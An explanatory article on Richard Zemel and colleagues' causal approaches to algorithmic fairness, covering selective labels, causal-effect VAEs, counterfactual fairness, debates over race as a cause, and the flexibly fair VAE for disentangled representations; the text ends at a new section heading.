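# Richard Zemel's causal approaches to fairness: causal awareness, disentanglement and dynamics

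## Zemel's fairness research and the causal ideas it uses

Algorithmic fairness is the study, within computer science, of whether automated decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or who stays in jail before trial, treat individuals and social groups justly. Most systems that make these decisions learn from records of earlier human decisions, which may have been unfair. Richard Zemel, a computer scientist at Columbia University, has worked on algorithmic fairness since about 2011. In 2019, he and his colleagues in Toronto published two papers on how to deal with problems in these records.

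David Madras led *Fairness through Causal Awareness* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2019), which treats group membership as a cause of both past decisions and their results. Elliot Creager led the other paper, on encoding data so that a user can later remove chosen attributes. Toniann Pitassi, a theoretical computer scientist, co-authored both. Zemel taught at the University of Toronto from 2000 to 2021 and was research director of the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto, before he moved to Columbia, according to his Columbia Engineering faculty profile, *Richard Zemel*.

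Two older papers lie behind this work. In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, including Pitassi and Zemel, proposed that a fair classifier should treat similar people similarly. They assumed that somebody, perhaps a regulator, supplies a task-specific distance d(x, y) between any two people, and they required that the probabilities of each decision for x and y differ by no more than that distance. The classifier's owner may pursue any goal within that limit. Dwork and colleagues acknowledged that the hard part is obtaining the distance. In *Learning Fair Representations* (2013), Zemel, Wu and colleagues tried to learn a restricted form of it from data. Their method assigns each person probabilistically to a small set of "prototypes". Training balances three aims: the two groups being compared should have the same average assignments, the assignments should preserve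 each person's features other than group membership, and they should predict the decision well. Any classifier could then use the resulting encoding. The paper won the 2023 *Test-of-Time Award* at ICML, a major machine-learning conference.

The 2013 paper warned that systems trained on historical data inherit past biases, but its third aim still takes the historical labels as the target, so the method doesn't account for bias in those labels. Zemel has since emphasized the data more. In an undated interview with RBC Borealis, the AI research arm of a Canadian bank, he said that "some of our biggest challenges come down to problems inherent in the datasets" and in how people collected them, and his basic advice to developers was to look for problems in both. He also doubted that any single number could measure fairness and expected a panel of measures, each with its own assumptions. He complained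 that fairness researchers mostly have to use very small or very old datasets because the relevant information is personal.

### Why a record of past decisions is not a neutral sample

A bank finds out whether an applicant repays only if it lends the money, and a judge finds out whether a defendant returns for trial only after releasing that defendant. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem*, which uses the bail example, points out that the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample of the population. The judge may have noticed something in the courtroom that is not in the defendant's file. If so, released defendants are probably safer than detained defendants with identical files, and a model trained on the released defendants will underestimate the risk of releasing the others.

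Madras and colleagues describe the problem more generally. A decision is an action that leads to an outcome, and the record contains only the outcome of the action taken. The outcome of the other action is missing for every person, so more data of the same kind won't fill the gap.

The recorded outcome can also be distorted. Madras and colleagues borrow an example from Kristian Lum and William Isaac, who studied predictive policing. A city has records of drug arrests, but not of all drug crimes. Police patrol more in heavily Black neighbourhoods, so they make more arrests there, and a model that fits the arrest data well will send them back to the same streets. Such a model may still be very accurate on held-out records, the usual standard in machine learning.

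This way of thinking has spread well beyond Zemel's group. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue that anyone who deploys a prediction system in a court or school is changing policy and should evaluate the deployment as a policy change. One of their examples is Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts, which an observational study suggested had little or no effect on students.

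### The causal vocabulary

In the policing example, the *treatment* T is the decision whether to send police to a neighbourhood on a given day. The term comes from medicine, but here it covers any decision about a person or place, including a harmful one. The *sensitive attribute* A is the characteristic with respect to which decisions should be fair, in this case the neighbourhood's majority race. The *outcome* Y is what follows the decision, in this case the number of arrests.

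A *confounder* is a variable that influences both the treatment and the outcome. Suppose that young patients are more likely to choose a new drug and also more likely to recover whatever they take. Age is then a confounder, and the records will make the drug look better than it is. Madras made a similar point about loans in a 2018 R&D World story. An algorithm might learn that people in a certain postal code repay less often, even though living there doesn't make anyone less likely to repay.

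To keep such things apart, researchers write down a *structural causal model*. It consists of a graph, with an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly affects, and a function for each variable that computes its value from its direct causes plus random noise. If A influences both the decision and the result, the model contains

T = f(A, noise) and Y = g(A, T, noise).

An *intervention*, written do(T = t), replaces the function that determines T with the constant t, which deletes every arrow into T and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. A randomized experiment does this physically by assigning treatment by coin toss. Intervening differs from conditioning. P(Y | do(T = 1)) is the distribution of outcomes if everybody received the treatment, whereas P(Y | T = 1) is the distribution among the people whom somebody chose to treat.

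An invented example shows how much the two can differ. There are two groups of 100 people. In group 1, the decision-maker treats 80 people, and the success rate is 0.7 with treatment and 0.6 without. In group 0, the decision-maker treats 20 people, and the success rate is 0.4 with treatment and 0.3 without.

| | Treated | Successes among treated | Untreated | Successes among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
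| Group 1 | 80 | 56 | 20 | 12 |
| Group 0 | 20 | 8 | 80 | 24 |
| Both | 100 | 64 | 100 | 36 |

Someone who ignores the groups sees 0.64 against 0.36 and concludes that treatment raises the chance of success by 0.28. Within each group, though, the gain is 0.10. To get the effect for the whole population, average the success rates over the groups in proportion to their size, which here means equal weights:

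P(Y = 1 | do(T = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55

P(Y = 1 | do(T = 0)) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45

The difference is 0.10. The other 0.18 comes from group membership, not treatment. Group 1 makes up 80% of the treated and 20% of the untreated, and its success rate is 0.3 higher than the other group's with or without treatment, which gives (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.3 = 0.18.

The correction uses the 20 untreated members of group 1 to estimate how the 80 treated members would have done without treatment. This assumes that, within a group, the choice of whom to treat was unrelated to people's prospects, which can't be confirmed from the table. If the decision-maker also picked out the more promising members of each group for treatment, based on an impression that nobody recorded, then the 0.10 is too high as well. Such an impression is a *hidden confounder*. The usual remedy, which the 2019 causal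 paper adopts, is to look for *proxies*, recorded features that carry noisy information about the missing variable, as income and address do about social class.

### Two criteria, and how they conflict

Fairness research has its own vocabulary, which is mostly not causal. Write Ŷ = 1 for a positive decision or prediction, such as granting a loan, and Y = 1 for a good outcome, such as repayment. *Demographic parity*, which the 2012-era papers call statistical parity, requires equal acceptance rates:

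P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

The demographic parity gap is the difference between the two sides. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, thought this criterion seriously flawed. A lender can satisfy it by accepting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as the percentages match. They proposed *equal opportunity* in its place, which looks only at people who would have a good outcome:

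P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

Suppose 60 of 100 applicants in group 1 would repay a loan, and 30 of 100 in group 0. A lender with perfect foresight accepts exactly those 90 people. Every repayer gets a loan, so equal opportunity holds, but the acceptance rates are 0.6 and 0.3, so parity fails. If the lender instead accepts 45 people from each group, repayers first, parity holds but equal opportunity fails. Only 45 of the 60 repayers in group 1 get a loan, a rate of 0.75, while all 30 repayers in group 0 do, along with 15 people who will default.

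It is possible to have both. The lender could accept 60 from each group, which covers every repayer, but 30 of the loans in group 0 would go to people who default. The conflict at this stage is a matter of cost. It becomes absolute if one also demands that people who would default have the same chance of a loan in both groups. Let t be the common acceptance rate for repayers and f the common rate for defaulters. Parity then requires

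0.6t + 0.4f = 0.3t + 0.7f,

and so t = f. The lender accepts repayers and defaulters at the same rate, and its decisions carry no information about who will repay. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove this in general for any two groups with different outcome rates. They also show that partial versions of the criteria can leave some predictive signal, with a harsher trade-off the more the groups' rates differ.

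Equal opportunity looks like the better criterion in this example, but it depends heavily on Y. If Y is an arrest record, equal opportunity is defined relative to arrests, which patrol patterns distort. Selective labels also make it hard to measure, because measuring it requires knowing which rejected applicants would have repaid. Demographic parity doesn't use outcomes, so *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) leaves it out of its analysis of missing outcomes.

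Hardt and colleagues themselves identified a deeper limit. Both criteria depend only on the joint statistics of decision, outcome and sensitive attribute. Two situations can have the same statistics but differ in which variables depend on which, and people may intuitively judge one fair and the other unfair. No test that uses only the statistics can distinguish them. This is probably the best argument for using causal models, but someone then has to defend the arrows in the causal graph, and the same statistics aren't enough to justify them.

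### Variational autoencoders

The two 2019 papers both build on the autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input after passing it through a compressed code. Zemel worked on the method during his doctorate, according to *Dr. Richard Zemel*, a profile by the Canadian AI association CAIAC. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced a probabilistic version, the *variational autoencoder* (VAE), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013).

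A VAE has two networks. The encoder takes a data point x, say one applicant's file, and returns a range of plausible codes instead of a single one: for each *latent* (unobserved) variable in the code it gives a mean and a spread. This distribution is q(z | x). The decoder takes a code z drawn from it and returns a distribution over possible files, p(x | z). There is also a *prior*, p(z), which says how codes should spread out over the whole population before anyone looks at a file. Usually it is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in each dimension. Training adjusts both networks to make the following quantity as large as possible:

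average of log p(x | z) over codes z drawn from q(z | x), minus KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first part, the reconstruction term, is high when the decoder gives high probability to the original file using only its code. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another, and it penalizes codes that stray from the prior. In one dimension, the divergence is 0 when the code distribution is identical to the prior. It rises to 2 if the mean moves from 0 to 2, and to about 1.8 if the mean stays at 0 but the standard deviation shrinks to 0.1. Training therefore favors a more precise code only where it improves reconstruction by more than it increases the divergence.

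*Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains that without the penalty, the network could give every input its own narrow, distant spot in the space of codes. Reconstruction would be excellent, but neighbouring codes would be unrelated. The penalty pushes the codes together and makes them overlap.

The whole quantity is called the *evidence lower bound* because it can never exceed log p(x), the log-probability that the model gives to the data. The gap is the divergence between the encoder's distribution over z and the correct distribution of z given x under the model. A high value therefore means that the model fits the data and the encoder infers the codes reasonably well, but z may not correspond to anything a social scientist could name. In the causal paper, z stands for the hidden confounders, which the encoder infers from proxies, while in Creager's 2019 paper it stands for the non-sensitive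 part of the code.

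## Group membership as a cause of past decisions and outcomes

The 2019 causal paper builds on an earlier model for estimating a treatment's effect on an individual when the main confounder is unrecorded. Louizos, Shalit, Zemel and colleagues presented that model in *Causal Effect Inference with Deep Latent-Variable Models* (2017), which was not about fairness. Their standard example of a confounder is a patient's socio-economic status, which affects both the drugs the patient can get and the patient's health. Postcode and job can serve as proxies for it.

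It is tempting to adjust for such proxies as if they were the confounder, but this gives the wrong answer. Suppose a drug cures everyone of a hidden type 0 and nobody of type 1, and the two types are equally common. Giving it to everybody would cure 50%. Doctors, however, give it to 80% of type 1 and only 20% of type 0, so 20% of treated patients recover. A recorded test identifies the type correctly 80% of the time. Someone who takes the cure rate among treated patients for each test result, and then averages the two rates, gets 28%. Among patients with the same test result, the doctors still treated too many of type 1. (The example follows one by Louizos and colleagues, with invented numbers.)

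Their solution, the *causal effect VAE*, has an encoder that infers the hidden confounder z from the proxies, the treatment and the outcome. Its decoder has separate parts that produce each of these from z. To estimate an effect, one sets the treatment by hand and averages the predicted outcome over plausible values of z.

Louizos and colleagues tested this on 11,984 pairs of American twins who weighed less than 2 kg at birth. The "treatment" was being the heavier twin and the outcome was death in the first year, so the records contain both possible outcomes. They hid one twin from each pair, chosen in a way that depended on the length of the pregnancy, and replaced that variable with three noisy copies. When the copies were accurate, all the methods predicted the hidden twin's outcome about equally well. As the noise grew, the new model got worse much more slowly than logistic regression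 or an ordinary neural network. On a benchmark that didn't require proxies, its error on new cases was 2.6, against 0.76 for the best method.

### Adding the sensitive attribute

Madras and colleagues' model has five variables. The sensitive attribute A and the hidden confounders Z have no causes within the model. Both can directly affect the recorded features X, the treatment T and the outcome Y, and T can also directly affect Y. In the policing example, a neighbourhood's majority race may affect its recorded statistics, whether police go there, and how many arrests they make once they arrive.

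The model assumes that Z and A are independent. It can still account for something like social class, which differs between racial groups, because Z only has to represent the part of class that doesn't depend on race. The networks can combine Z with A to rebuild the rest.

Madras and colleagues want to estimate three effects for a person with features x:

- T on Y: E[Y | do(T = 1), x, a] − E[Y | do(T = 0), x, a]. This tells a decision-maker which treatment to choose.
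- A on T: E[T | do(A = 1), x] − E[T | do(A = 0), x]. This measures bias in the old decisions.
- A on Y: E[Y | do(A = 1), x] − E[Y | do(A = 0), x], where the treatment changes along with A. This measures bias in whatever produced the recorded outcomes.

The graph lets them split the joint distribution into five factors:

P(A, Z, X, T, Y) = p(A) · p(Z) · p(X | A, Z) · p(T | A, Z) · p(Y | A, Z, T)

The term p(A) is the share of each group in the data, and p(Z) is the usual normal prior. Neural networks model the other three distributions. The networks for T and Y use a design called TARNet, in which everyone shares the lower layers, which then split into "arms". The network for T has one arm for each value of A, and the network for Y has four, one for each combination of A and T. Each person's record trains only the arm that matches their recorded values. The model estimates what would have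 happened under different values by running the same person through another arm.

The encoder is q(Z | X, A). Unlike the 2017 encoder, it doesn't see the treatment or the outcome, which makes it simpler to use on new people. Training maximizes the evidence lower bound, which here is the sum over all people of the average, over codes z drawn from q(z | x, a), of

log p(x | z, a) + log p(t | z, a) + log p(y | z, a, t) + log p(z) − log q(z | x, a).

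The first three terms reward codes that explain the features, the past decision and the outcome. The last two together penalize codes that differ from the prior.

Suppose that the model has learned the joint distribution correctly. The effect of treatment then follows from

P(Y | do(T = 1), X, A) = ∫ P(Y | T = 1, X, A, Z) P(Z | X, A) dZ.

Once Z and A are fixed, nothing else in the graph influences both T and Y. The outcomes of people who received the treatment therefore indicate what would happen if others with the same Z and A received it, so T = 1 can replace do(T = 1) inside the integral. Forcing a treatment on someone also doesn't change that person's hidden characteristics, so the weights are P(Z | X, A). Madras and colleagues handle the two effects of A in a similar way.

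### The infant-health experiment

Researchers cannot randomly assign race, so Madras and colleagues used partly simulated data. The records came from the Infant Health and Development Program, an American trial that gave premature, low-birth-weight babies intensive child care and home visits. A was the mother's race, coded as white or non-white, and Z was birth weight, which they hid from the models. The features of the babies and mothers are real, but formulas generate the treatments and outcomes, so the researchers know what each baby's outcome would be under every combination of A and treatment T. In the formulas, A = 1 adds 6 to the outcome.

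They compared four kinds of model across 500 random seeds. The first is a plain network that predicts the outcome from X, A and T. The second is a set of four separate networks, one for each combination of A and T. The third is a causal effect VAE that treats A as one more feature. The fourth is the new model, which has one version that uses A to infer Z and to produce X, and another that doesn't.

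The error for an effect is the root-mean-square difference between the true and estimated effects on individuals. The researchers also used each model to choose treatments, taking whichever had the better predicted outcome. *Regret* is how far the resulting average outcome falls short of the best possible. The *accuracy gap* is the difference between the two groups in how often the model picks the treatment that is really better. Lower values are better for all of these measures.

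| Model | A on T | T on Y | A on Y | Regret | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.681 | 4.51 | 3.28 | 0.37 | 0.042 |
| Four separate networks | 0.667 | 4.58 | 3.71 | 0.31 | 0.034 |
| Causal VAE, A as a feature | 0.665 | 3.80 | 3.04 | 0.21 | 0.033 |
| New model, A used for X and Z | 0.659 | 3.82 | 2.88 | 0.19 | 0.031 |
| New model, A not used for X and Z | 0.659 | 3.81 | 2.78 | 0.19 | 0.030 |

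Most of the improvement in treatment decisions comes from causal modeling in general. Moving from the plain network to the older causal VAE cuts regret from 0.37 to 0.21, and giving A its own role lowers it only to 0.19. The accuracy gap follows the same pattern, and the two causal models perform almost equally on the effect of T on Y. For the effect of A on Y, however, the two steps are about equally large. When the researchers also removed head size, the best remaining clue to birth weight, the older causal VAE did worse than the plain network (3.53 against 3.42), while the new model reached 3.25.

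It isn't clear that the causal arrows produced this improvement. Unlike the older model, the new one also has separate arms for each value of A, and Madras and colleagues suspect that the arms matter.

The paper doesn't discuss some weaknesses of the test that follow from the settings in its appendix. The simulator assigns treatment at random, with a probability near 0.7 when A = 0 and near 0.4 when A = 1. If the scoring compares a model's estimates with the random draws rather than the probabilities, even a perfect model scores about 0.66. (The two draws alone give √(0.7 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 0.67, and the influence of birth weight on the probabilities lowers this slightly.) The scores in the A-on-T column run from 0.659 to 0.681, so the column hardly separates the models. The A-on-Y column may contain some of the same noise, since that effect includes the change in treatment.

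The simulator also computes outcomes directly from X, whereas the model's graph has no arrow from X to Y, so the code has to contain everything in the features that matters for the outcome, not just birth weight. Finally, the simulator switches a baby's A without changing their features, so the experiment never really tests the arrow from A to X, which is meant to handle biased features. This may be why the version without that arrow did slightly better.

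### Whether the model finds the hidden confounder

The identification formula only helps if the model has recovered the joint distribution of all five variables, including Z, which is unobserved. Madras and colleagues acknowledge that each confounder needs an informative proxy, that it is hard to test whether a proxy is missing, and that the estimates may be wrong if one is. Louizos and colleagues concede that there is little theory about when training a VAE finds the true model.

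Rissanen and Marttinen (2021), in *A Critical Look at the Consistency of Causal Estimation with Deep Latent Variable Models*, tested the 2017 model on generated data with a known right answer. They checked whether the model's estimates approached that answer as the amount of data grew.

The estimates converged to the correct values when the variables were normally distributed, the relationships were linear and there were two independent proxies for the confounder. Rissanen and Marttinen proved this for a simple linear version of the model, provided that training reaches the best possible solution. The full neural version also converged, even though its latent code had ten dimensions and the true confounder had only one. It worked because VAEs tend to leave unneeded dimensions unused. When the researchers prevented this in a linear model, the estimates were wrong.

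When the confounder was binary, the estimates were reasonable but converged to the wrong value. A model with a binary code could find the right value, though it sometimes got stuck in training. That option is of limited use when the form of the hidden confounder is unknown, which is the situation the model was meant for.

Near-duplicate proxies caused a different failure. If two features carry almost the same information, the model gains so much from reconstructing both that its code copies the proxies and loses the hidden confounder. This is equivalent to adjusting for the proxies directly, the mistake in the drug example. Halving the weight on reconstruction fixed this in the simulation, but only because the researchers knew how much duplication they had put in. In a version of the infant-health data with one feature hidden, the model again adjusted for the proxies, and no single weight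 consistently gave the right answer.

Rissanen and Marttinen didn't test the 2019 fairness model, but there is reason to think it would do worse, because its encoder takes only X and A as input. Madras and colleagues reported that this simplification didn't change performance much. In the drug example, though, an encoder given only the test result can produce no more than a noisy copy of that result. A decoder trained on such codes learns the cure rate among treated patients with a given result, so the model's estimate will be 28% at best, however much data it has. The 2017 encoder is also given who took the drug and who recovered, so that model could do better.

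This argument follows from the training objective, not from an experiment. If it is right, the new model's good scores must come from something other than recovering birth weight. One possible explanation is the model's shared layers and separate arms. A comparison with a TARNet without a latent code would have helped to test this, but Madras and colleagues didn't include one.

### Counterfactual fairness

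A model that predicts outcomes under either value of A can also serve a definition of fairness that Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. A prediction is *counterfactually fair* if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group, with all the consequences that this would have had for the person's other features. Helwegen, Louizos and Forré (2020), in *Improving Fair Predictions Using Variational Inference In Causal Models*, give a formal definition, which in simplified notation is

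P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a).

The part after the bar describes the actual person, and Ŷ(a′) is the prediction this person would have received as a member of group a′. Demographic parity compares whole groups and involves no such counterfactual about an individual.

Madras and colleagues suggest assessing everybody as if they had the same value of A, but they didn't try it. Helwegen and colleagues' method first learns the causal relationships with a causal effect VAE and then trains a second predictor on only permissible information. It can block some routes from A to the outcome and leave open any that people consider fair. In their simulation with the infant data, blocking the direct effect of A made the two groups' predictions overlap but preserved the difference due to treatment. The method needs a correct graph and a good stand-in for every hidden confounder,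 so it has the problems described above. Helwegen and colleagues acknowledge that the VAE offers limited guarantees.

### Can race or sex be a cause?

All of this assumes that it makes sense to ask what would have happened if someone's race had been different. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, thought that it didn't, because a cause must be something to which each unit could have been exposed or not exposed. On this view, a student's schooling can cause a test score, but the student's race or gender can't, because it could not have been otherwise. Marini and Singer (1988), in *Causality in the Social Sciences*, objected that this makes what counts as a cause depend on problems of measurement. They counted determination from within a thing, as well as from outside it, as a type of causation.

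Madras and colleagues side with Marini and Singer. They also cite two attempts to make the idea more concrete. VanderWeele and Robinson interpret the effect of race as the effect of intervening on related factors that one can change. Sen and Wasow treat race as made up of several parts, some of which an experimenter can manipulate.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, raise a harder problem. They discuss a well-known 1970s case in which Berkeley admitted 44% of male applicants to its graduate schools but only 35% of female applicants. The gap vanished within departments; it arose because women applied more often to competitive ones. The usual causal graph has a direct arrow from sex to admission, which is supposed to represent discrimination, and another path that goes through choice of department.

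Such a graph requires *modularity*, meaning that it must be possible to change one mechanism without changing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that social categories lack this property. Belief in the resurrection, for example, is part of what Catholicism is, so neither being Catholic nor holding the belief causes the other. Likewise, they argue, the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in our society, not a separate effect of it. A trait without such associations, like attached earlobes, wouldn't raise a question of discrimination. They want researchers to diagram what makes up a category and then debate which ways of acting on it are wrong.

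Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) give the most developed reply in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*. They accept that names, schools and neighbourhoods may partly constitute race, but they put race and its constituents in two separate models at different levels of detail. If a bird that pecks at anything red pecks at a crimson object, it does so both because the object is crimson and because it is red. Both explanations are true even though nobody can change the redness while keeping the crimson. Likewise, race causes an outcome if changing the details that make up race changes the outcome. This account makes sense of a famous experiment in which résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than résumés with Black-sounding names.

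The reply works neatly only if different ways of changing race at the detailed level have about the same effect. Mossé and colleagues point out that changing "Greg" to "Jamal" on a résumé may not have the same effect as changing "Harvard" to "Howard", a historically Black university. They leave open whether race meets this condition across different settings, and say that someone must still make a moral judgment about which comparisons matter.

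Mossé and colleagues' reply defends résumé experiments better than it defends the 2019 fairness model, in which Madras and colleagues put A and X in one graph with an arrow between them. This seems harmless when A is a mother's race and X includes a baby's head size. But when X describes a neighbourhood, it may include part of what race is, and in that case Mossé and colleagues agree that a single graph is not enough. Anyone who thinks that race consists only of appearance and ancestry can still use the single graph.

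Some researchers avoid the dispute. *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (2021) leaves social categories out of the graph and includes at most one of the features that define a category. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) proposes "backtracking" counterfactuals, which describe how earlier circumstances would have had to differ for a person to be in another group. They don't require modularity because they leave every causal mechanism intact.

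## Representations that can be made fair to groups chosen later

With an encoding like the one in Zemel's 2013 paper, the developer must decide before training which attribute to hide. This is awkward for an organisation that encodes its data once and uses the result for many tasks. One task may call for fairness between the sexes and another for fairness between age groups, and hiding every attribute from the start could destroy information that some tasks need. In *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement*, Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019) proposed an encoding from which the user can remove attributes later, individually or in combination.

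Parity for each attribute doesn't guarantee parity for combinations of attributes. Suppose equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men apply to a lender, which accepts all the Black men and all the white women but nobody else. Both parity gaps are 0 because the lender accepts half of the women, half of the men, half of the Black applicants and half of the white applicants, even though it rejects every Black woman.

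### One part of the code for each attribute

The method is called the flexibly fair VAE, or FFVAE. It gives each person a code [z, b]. The part b has one number for each sensitive attribute, so b₁ might go with race, b₂ with sex and b₃ with being over 60. The part z, which stood for hidden confounders in the causal model, here holds everything else about the person. Creager and colleagues make three demands:

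- z is independent of every b.
- The b's are independent of one another.
- Each b is highly informative about its own attribute.

The numbers within z may depend on each other, since nobody needs to remove them one at a time.

To be fair to Black women over 60, the user drops b₁, b₂ and b₃, or replaces them with random noise, and trains an ordinary classifier on the rest of the representation. If these b's are independent of the rest and fully determine the three attributes, the rest contains no information about race, sex, age or any combination of them, so any classifier trained on it satisfies demographic parity for the subgroup. If a b captures its attribute only partly, z may contain some of the missing information, and dropping the b won't remove it.

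The encoder computes the code from x, a person's features other than the sensitive attributes, so training requires those attributes but using the code does not. This helps where the law restricts collecting them.

This method aims at demographic parity, a purely statistical criterion. It uses no causal graph and estimates no causal effects. Its link to the causal paper is the idea that separable factors produce the data, so that one can change or remove one factor without changing the others.

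### How training separates the parts

Training makes the following quantity as large as possible:

average of [log p(x | z, b) + α log p(a | b)] − γ KL(q(z, b) ‖ q(z) q(b₁) q(b₂) …) − KL(q(z, b | x) ‖ p(z, b))

The terms without α or γ are the reconstruction term and the prior penalty of an ordinary VAE. The α term trains each b to predict its attribute. A fixed S-shaped function turns b₁ into a probability for the first attribute with no further network in between, so b₁ itself must contain the information needed for the prediction. The γ term penalizes the divergence between q(z, b), the distribution of codes over the whole dataset, and the distribution that would result if z and the b's were independent. A larger α ties each b more closely to its attribute, and a larger γ penalizes dependence between the parts more heavily.

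The divergence in the γ term is hard to compute directly, so Creager and colleagues estimate it with an *adversary*, a second network trained alongside the encoder. They copy a batch of codes and shuffle z and each b separately across people, so a shuffled code may combine one person's z with a second person's b₁ and a third person's b₂. This keeps each part realistic but removes any association between the parts. The adversary learns to tell real codes from shuffled ones, and its log-odds estimate the log-ratio inside the divergence.

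Suppose b₁ and b₂ are each 0 or 1 equally often and always agree. The pair (1, 1) then makes up half of the real codes but only a quarter of the shuffled ones, so a good adversary assigns odds of 2 to 1 that it is real. The same is true of (0, 0), so the estimated divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. Training adjusts the encoder to reduce this divergence. If the adversary is strong enough to detect any dependence and still does no better than chance, the parts are independent.

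### Tests on shapes, neighbourhoods and faces

Creager and colleagues test the code with audits. They train the encoder on one part of the data, freeze it, and remove the relevant b's from the code. Then they train a small network on held-out data to predict a label the encoder never saw, and record its accuracy and parity gap. Two further audits check whether an attribute is easy to predict from its own b and hard to predict from the rest of the code.

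The first dataset contains artificial images of white shapes on a black background. The researchers sampled it so that shape was correlated with horizontal position. Shape and size were the sensitive attributes, and the task was to predict whether the object was in the left or right half of the image. They compared the FFVAE with three related models: β-VAE, which puts more weight on the prior penalty; FactorVAE, which penalizes dependence but doesn't use attribute labels; and a version of the FFVAE without the γ term. For these models, they removed the dimension most correlated with the sensitive attribute.

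All the models did well on size, which was unrelated to position. On shape, the FFVAE removed nearly all of the parity gap and lost very little accuracy, while none of the others cut the gap by more than about 0.05. For subgroups defined by both attributes, the FFVAE matched or beat the others almost everywhere.

A larger α also made it harder to recover shape from the rest of the code, so the labels helped with separation as well as prediction. Shape even became harder to predict from the rest of the code than from the true values of the object's position, size and other properties. The rest of the code must have lost some of the information in those values, or held it in a form the auditing network couldn't use.

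The paper's only causal remark is in an appendix. Codes learned from the correlated images kept their factors fairly well separated on images without the correlation. Creager and colleagues interpret this as partial invariance to interventions on the sensitive attributes and relate it to counterfactual fairness.

The results on real data were weaker. The *Communities and Crime* dataset has 120 statistics on each of 1,994 neighbourhoods, and the task was to predict violent crime. The sensitive attributes were the percentage of Black residents, the average income of Black residents and the percentage of residents who don't speak English well. The FFVAE was generally more accurate than the other methods, but it didn't do best on every combination of attributes. Creager and colleagues attributed its greater accuracy to its use of the attribute labels in training.

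CelebA has more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities with 40 labels each. Creager and colleagues chose "chubby", "eyeglasses" and "male" as sensitive attributes, partly because they are only weakly correlated, and predicted "heavy makeup". The adversary didn't work well on a dataset this large, so they used a different estimate of dependence. They compared the FFVAE only with β-VAE, and neither was better overall. The FFVAE was more accurate at every level of the parity gap for men without glasses, but it never reached a low gap for people who were neither chubby nor wearing glasses.

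In the CelebA test, the researchers trained their classifiers on random draws of z. Classifiers trained on the encoder's means were more accurate but had a much larger parity gap. So the means apparently still carried a good deal of information about the sensitive attributes, and the noise in the random draws was hiding it.

Each dataset had only one held-out label, which is weak evidence for a code meant to serve unknown tasks. *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (2024) shows how much the choice of task can matter for methods that, unlike the FFVAE, learn from a particular task label. When their codes were used for a different task on a health dataset, the parity gap was sometimes larger than with an unfair baseline. In an outside comparison in *Fair Representation* (2021), the FFVAE was the fairest of the existing methods tested, but it lost a lot of accuracy.

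### When the attributes are correlated

The three demands conflict whenever the sensitive attributes are related. If b₁ determines race, b₂ determines income group, and b₁ and b₂ are independent, then race and income group must also be independent, which they aren't in most real populations.

If two attributes each split the population in half and agree for 80% of people, their mutual information, which measures how much one reveals about the other, is about 0.19 nats. Two b's that determine these attributes must share at least that much information, so the γ penalty is at least 0.19γ when prediction is perfect. The trained b's must therefore be less independent or less accurate, depending on α and γ. If they are less independent, a user who drops the b for race still has information about race in the b for income. Dropping both would remove that information, but then the user can't keep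 income while removing race, which was the purpose of having separate parts. Creager and colleagues acknowledge that research on disentanglement offered little guidance on correlated attributes.

Predictions can be unfair even when the sensitive factor and the target are independent, because an image mixes the two together and a classifier may not separate them properly. In *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Abbati and colleagues (2019) examined 12,600 models trained on images without labels for the underlying factors. They treated one factor, such as an object's color, as sensitive and another, always independent of it, as the target. The average shift in predictions when the sensitive factor was fixed reached 15–25% on five of the seven datasets. More disentangled representations tended to be fairer by nearly all measures of disentanglement, although Locatello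 and colleagues caution that a different selection of models might show a different pattern.

Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021) later tested what happens when the factors are not independent. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, they trained 4,260 models, many of them on images in which two factors were correlated. They also proved that when the true factors are correlated, a model whose prior treats the parts of its code as independent can match the data perfectly only if its code mixes the factors. For example, foot length and height are correlated, so a model with a separate, independent number for each would generate many tall people with tiny feet, who hardly exist in the data. The model fits better if one number stands for overall size and another for deviations from the usual proportions.

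The experimental results matched the proof. In one image dataset, Träuble and colleagues correlated an object's size with the viewing angle. Their score for how entangled the two factors were in the code rose from 0.08 without correlation to 0.38 with the strongest correlation, although the rise was much smaller on two other datasets. Unfairness also increased as the correlation became stronger.

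Träuble and colleagues found two remedies. The first uses a few labeled examples to replace a trained model's two entangled numbers with direct estimates of the factors. With 100 labels, this cut the score from 0.38 to 0.17, and 10,000 labels lowered it only to 0.15. The simple version can fail for factors without a natural order, such as color. The second remedy trains the model on pairs of images that differ in a single factor, which often gave perfect disentanglement. It is hard to see how to apply this to people, because nobody can supply a second record of the same person with only their race changed. Träuble and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

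They didn't test the FFVAE. Its prior also treats the parts of the code as independent, which encourages the same mixing, but its attribute labels discourage it. The labels still can't remove the conflict between independent b's and correlated attributes.

### The cost of removing group information

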